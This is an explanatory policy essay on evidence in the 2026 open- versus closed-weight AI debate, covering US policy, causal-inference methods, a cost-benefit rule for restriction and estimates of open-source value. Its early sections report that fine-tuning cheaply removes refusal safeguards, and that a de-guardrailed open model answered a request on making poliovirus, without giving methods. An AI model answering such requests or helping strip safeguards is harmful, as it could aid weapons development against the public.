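# Evaluating the evidence used in open-versus-closed AI policy arguments

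## What is being decided and what evidence is cited

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users can access it only through the service they provide. During 2026 governments, especially the US government, argued over whether to promote, leave alone, test or restrict open-weight models. The argument intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models of early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

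### What a downloader gets

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and uses the result to compute which word is likely to come next. During training, a program adjusts the weights to improve these predictions, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and a strong enough computer can therefore run the model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others fit on a personal device. Many users never download the weights and instead pay a hosting company to run the model.

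Open-weight is a weaker condition than fully open-source. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes open-weight models as ones whose parameters are public without the full training code or datasets. A fully open-source model includes both, so outsiders could in principle retrace how its makers built it. This difference matters for arguments that compare open models to open-source software. Programmers can find flaws in software by reading its source code, but weights are far harder to read, so outsiders mostly scrutinize an open-weight model by running it, probing it and observing its behavior.

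Someone who downloads a model can run it privately and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to adjust its weights and change its behaviour. A bank might do this with its own customer queries. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, monitors accounts and bans abusers. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is stored in the weights. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a private copy, and some further training on examples of compliance can remove the refusals. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that fine-tuning can remove closed models' safety features too, although the customer does it through a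 service that the developer can monitor and switch off.

A developer also cannot recall a model once it is released. It can delete its own copy and publish a corrected version, but the copies on other people's machines keep working, and their owners do not have to update. Those copies can become hard to recognise. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, observes that a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

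### Six decisions

"Open versus closed" is shorthand for at least six separate decisions, and a finding that bears heavily on one may be worthless for another.

A government can subsidise open models, for instance by paying for computing time or shared datasets. The House committees list building an American alternative first among their recommendations, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes a similar appeal from two senior House Republicans. Justifying a subsidy requires evidence that the money would produce something the market would not have produced unaided. High usage figures do not show this, since a product that is already spreading fast may need no help.

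Exempting open models from tests that closed models undergo requires a different kind of evidence. The usefulness of open models doesn't justify an exemption, because closed models are useful too. The usual argument is that testing would be pointless because testers would examine a model with its safeguards, while criminals would use a copy without them. MacCarthy rejects this, arguing that removable safety features are still worth installing. A more practical answer is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the modified model.

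To require tests before release, a government needs to know that the tests predict real danger well enough to act on the results, and that someone will act on a bad result. MacCarthy concludes that a mandatory review must come with a ban on models that fail it.

A government could also delay a release or narrow it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and the risk of the setting. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds the option of giving some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. The case for delay depends on how much defenders get done in the extra time and how soon another developer releases an equivalent model. Hedlin cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that in July the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in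 cyber capability. A delay much longer than that would need agreement from developers in several countries.

Justifying restrictions on foreign models requires evidence related to their origin. Relevant evidence would concern hidden behaviour, commercial dependence, or illicit distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). The ease of removing safeguards does not justify these restrictions, because a criminal can remove safeguards from an American open-weight model just as easily.

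A ban needs the most evidence. Its supporters would have to show that the harm outweighs everything the models are good for, and that a ban would keep the models from the people who do the harm. MacCarthy argues that a ban could work tolerably well, since most people get weights from a download platform such as Hugging Face or run them on large American clouds, and US law reaches both. He also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects that only law-abiding companies and researchers would lose access. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) considers, among other questions, whether anyone could implement a ban at all. Brookings opposes banning Chinese models. It compares the idea to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, and says those tariffs have raised prices. Hardly anyone asks for a blanket ban on open weights. Astral Codex Ten's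 *Open Questions On Open Weights* looked for a leader of the side that wants one and concluded that nobody had admitted to being it.

### Policy at the end of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it does not mention open weights.

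The framework that followed apparently exempts open models. Officials took companies through it on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on those meetings, reported that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. By the same account, the document does not define "state of the art" and says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told executives at the same meetings that they were considering adding open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED story that open models would be covered once they reached frontier capability. The administration has not publicly confirmed this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the administration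 had still not published the framework and that it remained unclear which models were covered. Everything known about the exemption therefore comes from unnamed sources describing a document that outsiders cannot check.

The exemption also has little bearing on Chinese developers, who had no reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Policy on those models has developed separately. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. In November Reuters reported, in a story republished as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), that officials were considering making American companies state on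 their websites that they use Chinese models. By mid-November officials had neither restricted nor punished Chinese AI companies.

Congress is considering proposals that differ in direction. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Senate negotiators have a draft, reported in September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), that would place a duty of care on AI firms, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The White House's national security technology strategy, released in August, lists 15 critical areas but does not mention open weights. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) expects a later AI plan to settle the matter.

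The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's estimates of the capability gap are the most visible official contribution to the dispute, and American writers on both sides use them.

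### The claims for openness

On 24 July, eight days after the release of Kimi K3, a group of technology companies issued an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es put the number of signatories at more than 230. The letter asks the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It rests these requests on claims about how the world works:

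- Open weights lower costs, because an organisation can build on an existing model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task.
- They increase competition among model developers and also among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, and this competition speeds up innovation.
- They protect customers from dependence on a single supplier.
- They improve security, because many outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
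- They help defenders, who need models as capable as those the attackers use.
- Restrictions on them may drive innovation overseas.

The letter gives no figures for any of this and cites no study. It supports the security claim with a comparison to open-source software, which it says showed that transparency can be safer than obscurity. It concedes that the risks are "real and distinct", that developers cannot control weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It doesn't quantify these risks either, so a reader cannot tell how large a benefit its signatories expect or how much risk they would accept for it. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had recommended in 2024 that the government begin by collecting evidence.

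Later statements from the same side made similar claims. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### The claims for limits

People who want limits rely most on how easily safeguards can be removed. The House committees say that removing them from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. MacCarthy writes that it takes minutes in some cases, and Lawfare cites research from May 2026 that found it quick and painless. MacCarthy also describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its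 refusals were gone. The demonstration does not establish whether the answer was correct or whether a person without training could have used it.

A second group of claims concerns what the models can do. According to the House report, an American AI developer found in September that Zhipu's model could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model whose capabilities had kept it from general release five months earlier. The report's foreword does not name the developer, which competes with Zhipu, but it also cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body with nothing to sell, which called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. As evidence of actual harm, the committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese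 testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Not all incidents implicate open weights, however. In the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a test of its own models.

The committees' case against Chinese models in particular is about dependence, and they argue it by analogy with network equipment. Small American carriers bought cheap equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The evidence of current dependence is mostly usage data. Reuters reported that the three models that processed the most text on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese. The committees' own examples are narrower. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and inventory work at three companies. One of them, Airbnb, told Reuters that its AI runs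 "overwhelmingly" on American models.

The most direct reply to the letter came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models. Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its claims about access, competition and customer control, and denies ever having sought a ban. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives biology as a counter-example, since a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence takes years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. He presents this as a worry that should be settled by rigorous testing before release, which he wants for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The remaining dispute is narrower than the public quarrel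 suggests, and much of it can be measured.

### Who stands to gain

The letter's signatories include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing. Free models raise demand for both. DoorDash also signed, and its co-founder has said the company routes some internal tasks through Kimi. MacCarthy credits the August exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association.

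Closed developers gain from the opposite policy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules shield the largest firms from competitors. Amodei writes that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denies that this is his aim. OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because it has an open model and signed the July letter. Some who defend access have no product at stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

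A claim can be true even when the company making it has a commercial motive, but it counts for more once someone without a stake has checked it with their own measurements. This applies to a saving reported by a company selling chips and to a danger that a closed lab reports in a rival's model. The table matches common claims to the kind of evidence people offer for them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of evidence offered |
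|---|---|---|
| Open models lower costs | The July letter, the Business Software Alliance | Assertion in the letter; elsewhere money estimates, prices and surveys |
| They increase competition and innovation | The July letter | Assertion in the letter; elsewhere studies comparing outcomes with and without openness |
| Outside scrutiny makes them safer | The July letter | Comparison with open-source software |
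| Criminals would get capable models anyway | Opponents of a ban | Marginal-risk analysis |
| Safeguards come off cheaply | House committees, MacCarthy | Technical tests and demonstrations |
| Open models are close to dangerous capability | House committees | Capability tests |
| They could help people make biological weapons | Amodei | Forecasts and historical comparison; elsewhere human trials |
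| They have already helped attackers | House committees | Incident records |
| American firms are becoming dependent on Chinese models | House committees | Adoption figures and the Huawei comparison |

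## What a claim must show before it can support a decision

Most claims on both sides of this dispute are about cause and effect, such as the claim that open weights make software cheaper, or attacks easier, than they would otherwise be. An invented example shows what it takes to establish such a claim. A regional government gives small software firms vouchers for computing time, which they can spend only on running open-weight models. It wants to know whether the vouchers raise the firms' revenue.

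### The outcome nobody sees

For a single firm, the effect of a voucher is its revenue next year with the voucher minus its revenue next year without it. Only one of these outcomes will happen, and the other, the counterfactual, can never be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many firms instead. If Y₁ is a firm's revenue with a voucher and Y₀ its revenue without one, the average effect is E(Y₁) − E(Y₀), where E means the average over all the firms. Firms that received vouchers supply an estimate of E(Y₁), and firms that did not supply an estimate of E(Y₀). Subtracting one estimate from the other works only if the two groups would have earned the same, on average, had the government treated them alike, which must be assumed because nobody can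 observe it.

Holland also points out that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The effect of open weights" is undefined until someone names the alternative, which might be closed models at today's prices, last year's open models, or no AI at all.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to measure. In the voucher case, it could be the average effect on firms that applied or on all small firms, and the outcome could be revenue after one year or survival after five. A government would need a different estimand before banning open weights, because a ban would take the models away from firms that have already built products on them, while a voucher brings in firms that were undecided about using them.

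Suppose that firms with vouchers increased their revenue by 20% and firms without them by 8%. Several things besides the vouchers could produce that 12-point gap. One is confounding, since skilled engineers may make a firm more likely both to apply and to grow. Growth may also lead to adoption, which is reverse causation, if firms that are already growing have the spare staff to try new models. The gap could also come from selection, which concerns the firms that end up in each group. Perhaps only firms that expected to gain applied, or the records cover only firms that were still trading a year later.

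Even the direction of the error is hard to guess. Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022), in *Labour by Design*, give the example of job training. Trainees tend to have less education and lower past earnings than other workers, so a helpful programme can look harmful. Their earnings also tend to dip just before they enrol and would partly recover anyway, which can make a useless programme look helpful. Better statistical methods do not reliably solve this. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took an employment programme that had assigned places at random, replaced its control group with people from ordinary surveys, and applied the best methods of the day. He got a wide range of estimates, failed to reproduce the experimental result, and found that the standard checks did not show which estimates came closest.

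### Four study designs and their assumptions

The government could run a randomised trial by drawing lots among the applicants. On average, the winners and losers will match in skill, ambition and everything else that came before the draw, so a later difference must come from the vouchers or from chance, and chance matters less as the number of firms grows. The design still assumes that one firm's voucher does not affect another firm's revenue. If winners take customers from losers, the gap between them overstates what the vouchers added to the region. The larger obstacle is that governments rarely assign important policies by lot. Hull and colleagues find it hard to imagine officials raising the minimum wage in randomly chosen places, and a random ban on open weights is no easier to imagine.

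Difference-in-differences estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in places with and without it. Suppose average revenue rises from $200,000 to $260,000 in a region with vouchers and from $150,000 to $190,000 in a neighboring region without them. The rises are $60,000 and $40,000, so the estimated effect is $20,000. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without vouchers both regions' revenue would have changed by the same amount. If it would have grown by the same *percentage* instead, the voucher region would have reached about $253,000 without vouchers, and the estimated effect would be only about $7,000. David Card and Alan Krueger used this design in 1994 to study a minimum-wage rise in New Jersey and found no evidence that it reduced low-wage employment.

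Researchers often check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy began. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains why that check can mislead. The design also assumes that nobody reacts in advance, and an early gap may come from different underlying trends, from anticipation, or from both. For example, companies that expect a ban on open weights might download the models the week before.

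An instrumental variable influences whether people receive a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. In a classic example, Joshua Angrist used the American draft lottery to estimate how military service affected later earnings. In the voucher lottery, some winners will never use their vouchers and some losers will pay for open models themselves. Suppose 60% of winners and 20% of losers end up using the models, and winners earn $6,000 more on average. The lottery changed the behaviour of 40% of firms, so the estimated effect on each of those firms is $6,000 ÷ 0.4, or $15,000. This estimate applies only to firms that adopted because they won, not to those that would have adopted anyway or never would. The calculation fails if winning helps in some other way, for instance because firms advertise the award to customers. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) describes the assumption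 that there is no such other effect as the most critical in the method and typically the most controversial. The method also requires that no firm adopts open models *because* it lost.

Event studies track a price around the date of some news. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) collected the dates of 23 open and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. In his simplest analysis, long-term US government bond yields rose by about a tenth of a percentage point from 15 trading days before the median open release to 15 days after it. They fell by about as much around the median closed release. Attributing these changes to the releases requires assuming that the release dates were unrelated to anything else that moves bond yields. Thirty trading days is long enough for other news to move yields, and some of Björkegren's checks could not clearly separate the rise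 around open releases from the prevailing trend. The contrast between open and closed releases held up better, but he is cautious about interpreting it. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains differently or expect firms to borrow more to use them, or the release dates might coincide with market movements for unrelated reasons.

### Why a result may not travel

A study's findings may not hold outside the setting it examined, a question known as external validity. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, argue that "it worked there" gives no straightforward reason to believe "it will work here". Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, but when California cut class sizes quickly and on a large scale, the policy failed. The state had to hire less experienced teachers and take over rooms that schools had used for other activities. Small classes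 needed good teachers and spare rooms, which Hardie and Cartwright call helping factors.

Their other example concerns how people describe the cause. A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu gave mothers food, or money for it, along with education in how to use them, and children ate better. The same programme had no effect in Bangladesh, where the mother-in-law controls the household's food. The programme worked in Tamil Nadu by giving food and training to the person who runs the kitchen, but in Bangladesh it gave them to someone else. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) therefore requires evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in both places, and that all the supporting factors are present for at least some people in the new one.

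General resemblance between two places is therefore a poor guide to whether a result in one will hold in the other, as a World Bank blog post on Cartwright and Hardie's work also notes. The savings that American firms achieved with open models may depend on cheap computing and on engineers who can maintain the models. A ministry that lacks both may save nothing, even in a country that is otherwise similar. The same problem applies to claims of harm. If a model helped a professional security tester break into a system, the same help would matter to a novice only if the novice also had whatever the tester brought to the task.

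### False certainty

*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes all empirical research as combining assumptions with data to draw conclusions. With the data fixed, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are harder to believe. Officials still tend to want a single number. Manski repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Johnson a range and Johnson rejects it.

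Two American studies of cocaine policy show how conflicting estimates can share the same weaknesses. In 1994 the research organisation RAND estimated that cutting US consumption by 1% would cost $783 million through controls in the producing countries and $34 million through treating users. In 1997 the Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of interdiction in those countries at a few tens of millions of dollars. Advocates of treatment cited RAND, while advocates of interdiction cited the Institute. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and concluded that neither offered a credible basis for policy. Manski was later struck less by their differences than by the weak data and unsupported assumptions they shared.

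His remedy is to show how the answer changes with the assumptions. With Daniel Nagin, he studied whether confining young offenders in Utah made them more likely to reoffend. The data suggest that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges choose sentences to minimise it, but would reduce it if judges simply confine the offenders they consider high-risk. Readers can then debate the real point of disagreement, which is how judges behave.

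### A rule for restricting

To use evidence in a decision, a government has to compare what a restriction prevents with what it costs. Suppose an open-weight release would raise the probability of some disaster over the next few years by Δp. This is the marginal risk, the part that existing models and other technologies do not already pose. If the disaster would cost L, the release adds an expected loss of Δp × L. A restriction removes only part of that, because some of the people who would misuse the model will get an equivalent elsewhere. Call the share it does remove s. The restriction then prevents an expected loss of s × Δp × L. If it also gives up benefits worth B over the same period, the government should restrict when

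**s × Δp × L > B**

or, put another way, when Δp is greater than B ÷ (s × L).

In this invented example, a release raises the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. A restriction would prevent half of that added risk but give up $5 billion in benefits. The threshold is $5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion), or 1%, so the restriction is worth its cost if the release adds more than one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The table shows how far the threshold moves when these inputs change.

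| Invented case | B | L | s | Threshold for Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 1% |
| Most misusers find a substitute | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1 | 5% |
| Smaller disaster | $5 billion | $100 billion | 0.5 | 10% |
| Larger benefits given up | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5 | 10% |
| A cheap testing requirement that prevents little | $50 million | $1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.05% |

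The rule is crude because it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion, though many people would pay extra to avoid the larger loss. It also ignores who bears the loss and who benefits. But it requires an advocate to supply four numbers, and most public arguments about open weights include only one or two. Evidence that a model is dangerous helps estimate Δp and L, but not s. If s is below 0.005 in the starting case, no level of danger justifies the restriction, because the restriction would prevent almost none of the danger.

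Two 2026 works concentrate on s. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a developer's choice between controlled access, early access for defenders, and open release with or without safeguards. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same capability. Under one simple assumption about how people find substitutes, withholding gives attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In that case s could be negative, since the restriction would leave the world more exposed. Commey does not conclude that release is best, because each of the four policies comes out best under some set of inputs. The ranking can reverse if some criminals are opportunistic and would not look for a substitute, or if some losses cannot be undone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes a firmer position, arguing that restriction on its own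 pushes the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. That would lower s, but the size of the effect has to be measured, and it will differ between a state intelligence service and a teenager.

Manski's advice applies here too. Suppose B and L stay as in the starting case, but experts will say only that s is between 0.1 and 0.9 and Δp is between 0.1% and 3%. The expected loss prevented is then between $100 million and $27 billion, compared with benefits of $5 billion. An analyst who reports the midpoint has no good reason for the resulting verdict, but one who reports the range can at least tell the government that better estimates of s and Δp would be worth paying for.

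### When waiting is worth something

The ordinary cost-benefit rule treats the choice as now or never, but a government can lift a restriction later and cannot undo a release. According to the OECD, the rule needs changing only when a decision is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain and there is a chance to learn more. The information gained by delaying an irreversible step then has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

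In an extension of the invented example, B stays at $5 billion, L at $1 trillion and s at 0.5. Experts give an 80% chance that the model adds no risk and a 20% chance that it adds 3%. The average Δp is 0.6%, below the 1% threshold, so the simple rule favours release. Release brings $5 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected losses that a permanent restriction would have prevented, so release comes out $2 billion ahead.

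Now suppose a year of testing would settle the matter, at a cost of $500 million in delayed benefits. If the model turns out to be safe, the government allows its release and society gains $4.5 billion. If it turns out to be dangerous, the government keeps the restriction and gains nothing. Waiting is worth 0.8 × $4.5 billion, or $3.6 billion, which beats immediate release. The amended rule is to hold back for now if

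**s × Δp × L + Q > B**

where Q is the value of being able to decide after the tests, measured against a permanent restriction. Here that is $3 billion plus $3.6 billion, against $5 billion. Most of Q comes from the information. A year's wait followed by release regardless would be worth only $1.5 billion, so the quasi-option value is the remaining $2.1 billion.

The argument for delaying a release is weaker if nobody learns anything during the wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the original case for postponement assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone went ahead. That is partly true of AI models. Testers can measure a model's capabilities before its developer publishes the weights, but only a release would show what thousands of outsiders would do with it, for good or ill.

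Delay can do permanent damage as well. Researchers may move abroad, or customers may settle on a rival's product and stay there.

### Who has to prove what

People in this debate usually argue about who should have to produce the evidence rather than putting numbers into such a rule. The best-known argument of this kind was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to the governor that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties.

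Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto of the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. In the terms of the rule, he doubted that cost was a good proxy for Δp. He did not say how much evidence would have been enough. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped to write it, and rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

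In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to calls for evidence by arguing that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it, and lawyers routinely advise them against writing down the dangers of their own products. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof that their products caused harm. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

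Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports quickly, because those produce the missing information. They list 15 measures of this kind and say the burden on developers would be light.

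That is plausible for closed developers, but open developers would find some of the 15 much harder. One would require companies to monitor and report on how people use their models after release, which open developers cannot do for copies that people run privately. A strict version of that rule would in effect restrict open weights.

Casper and colleagues criticised an article in which seventeen researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They noted that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The disagreement about what to do has since narrowed. In 2025, several of the seventeen, writing with a larger group, acknowledged that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. The group asked governments to encourage tests before release, require more disclosure, track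 harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. It also favoured agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which response, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and historical experience as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, makes the opposing case. It holds that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It argues that vague liability rules burden open developers most, because closed developers control their models and can comply more easily. It adds that a risk depends on confidence in the estimate as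 well as on the probability and size of the harm, and that estimates of catastrophe deserve little confidence.

That last step is questionable. Low confidence in Δp means that the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate. That is a reason to investigate and sometimes to wait, but it does not by itself reduce the expected loss. The benefits in B are often just as uncertain, so the same discount would have to apply to them. The essay, published in August 2025, also relied on the now dated view that the best models gave criminals only negligible help. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological or chemical weapons. Those companies made a choice about the burden of proof, since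 they acted without evidence that the danger was real.

Manski describes what happens when each side insists that the other prove its case. An analyst can keep any assumption the data do not contradict and say it stands until someone disproves it. "Safe until proved dangerous" and "dangerous until proved safe" are both assumptions of that kind. In Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026), he makes the same complaint about both camps in the climate debate and proposes treating policy as insurance, which people buy because they do not know what will happen. How much insurance is worth buying depends on the premium. A testing requirement that costs little needs only weak evidence of danger, as the last line of the table shows. The two sides are already close on such measures. Casper and colleagues include outside risk assessment among their 15 measures, and the AI Frontiers essay would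 accept mandatory third-party evaluations before release if they proved necessary.

### Five questions for any study

The same five questions apply to studies of benefits and of harms. One familiar claim to test them on is that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, cut Nvidia's value by a sixth in January 2025. The figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

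1. *Which estimand?* Taboga reports the change in Nvidia's share price between the market's close on 24 January and its close on 27 January, which was −17.0%. That reflects what investors expected of one company. It is not a measure of what open weights are worth.
2. *Which counterfactual?* There is none in these figures, since Taboga makes no attempt to estimate what the shares would have done without the release. Even a good estimate would compare R1 with no R1. To isolate the effect of openness, one would have to compare it with a closed model of the same quality at the same price.
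3. *Which rival explanations?* Companies were reporting their earnings that week. Investors were also reacting to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, which would have been news about the demand for chips even if DeepSeek had kept the weights to itself.
4. *How far does it transfer?* Only to releases that bring similar news. Kimi K3 was also open but cost nearly as much to use as its closest closed rivals. Nvidia fell 4.6% around its release, in days that also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Shares in Zhipu, a rival of Kimi K3's developer, lost 35.1%.
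5. *Which decision could it change?* A useful finding shifts an estimate of s, Δp, L or B for some policy that a government is considering. Nvidia's share price does not do this, because a loss to its shareholders may be a gain to everyone who buys computing, and the figure does not show which is larger.

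## Estimates of the money value of openness

In the rule for restricting, B is the value of whatever a restriction gives up. Advocates of openness have two well-known figures for B. One is $8.8 trillion, an estimate of what companies would have to spend if open-source software vanished and each rebuilt the parts it uses. The other is $24.8 billion, an estimate of what buyers of AI models could have saved in 2025 by moving from closed models to open-weight ones. The MIT economist Frank Nagle co-wrote both studies. He has a stake in the answer because he is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects and has about 1,500 member companies, but the studies include enough of their working for others to check it.

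### Two prices for the same code

Open-source software is free, so economists cannot value it by adding up sales. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024), sponsored by the Linux Foundation, instead uses replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to rebuild the software. The estimate depends on which packages companies use, how much labour it would take to write each one again, and what that labour costs.

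The usage data describe the end of 2020 and come from two sources. Census II, an earlier project of the Linux Foundation and Harvard, counted the open-source packages inside companies' own products, using records from firms that scan code for security and licensing problems. BuiltWith, a commercial service, scans websites and records the software they run on.

To estimate labour they counted lines of code and applied COCOMO II, a standard model that predicts programming effort from a program's length. In its usual form, before adjustments for the skill of the team and the difficulty of the job, the model is

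**person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.10**

A package of 10,000 lines would take about 37 person-months to write. A package of 100,000 lines would take about 466, more than ten times as many, because larger teams spend more of their time coordinating. Multiplying the person-months by a monthly wage gives the cost. The method is crude, since one programmer may do in 200 lines what another does in 1,000, and the longer version gets a higher estimate.

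Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, explains how *The Value of Open Source Software* reached its two main estimates. Rebuilding every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion, the supply-side value. Multiplying the cost of each package by the number of companies using it gives a total of $8.8 trillion, the demand-side value. The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, so the average package is used by roughly 2,100 companies, counting expensive packages more heavily. A later Linux Foundation report, *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side value. Most of that spread comes from the choice of programmers' wages.

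A hypothetical package that would cost $1 million to rebuild and has 2,000 firms as users has a supply-side value of $1 million and a demand-side value of $2 billion. The values differ only in whether the package, if it vanished, is assumed to be rebuilt once or by every firm separately. Outcomes in between are also possible.

| If the package vanished | Cost |
|---|---|
| One team rebuilds it and gives it away | $1 million |
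| A vendor rebuilds it and charges $5,000; 1,200 firms pay, and 800 do without and lose $2,000 each | $7.6 million to the firms |
| Ten groups of 200 firms each rebuild it | $10 million |
| Every firm rebuilds it alone | $2 billion |

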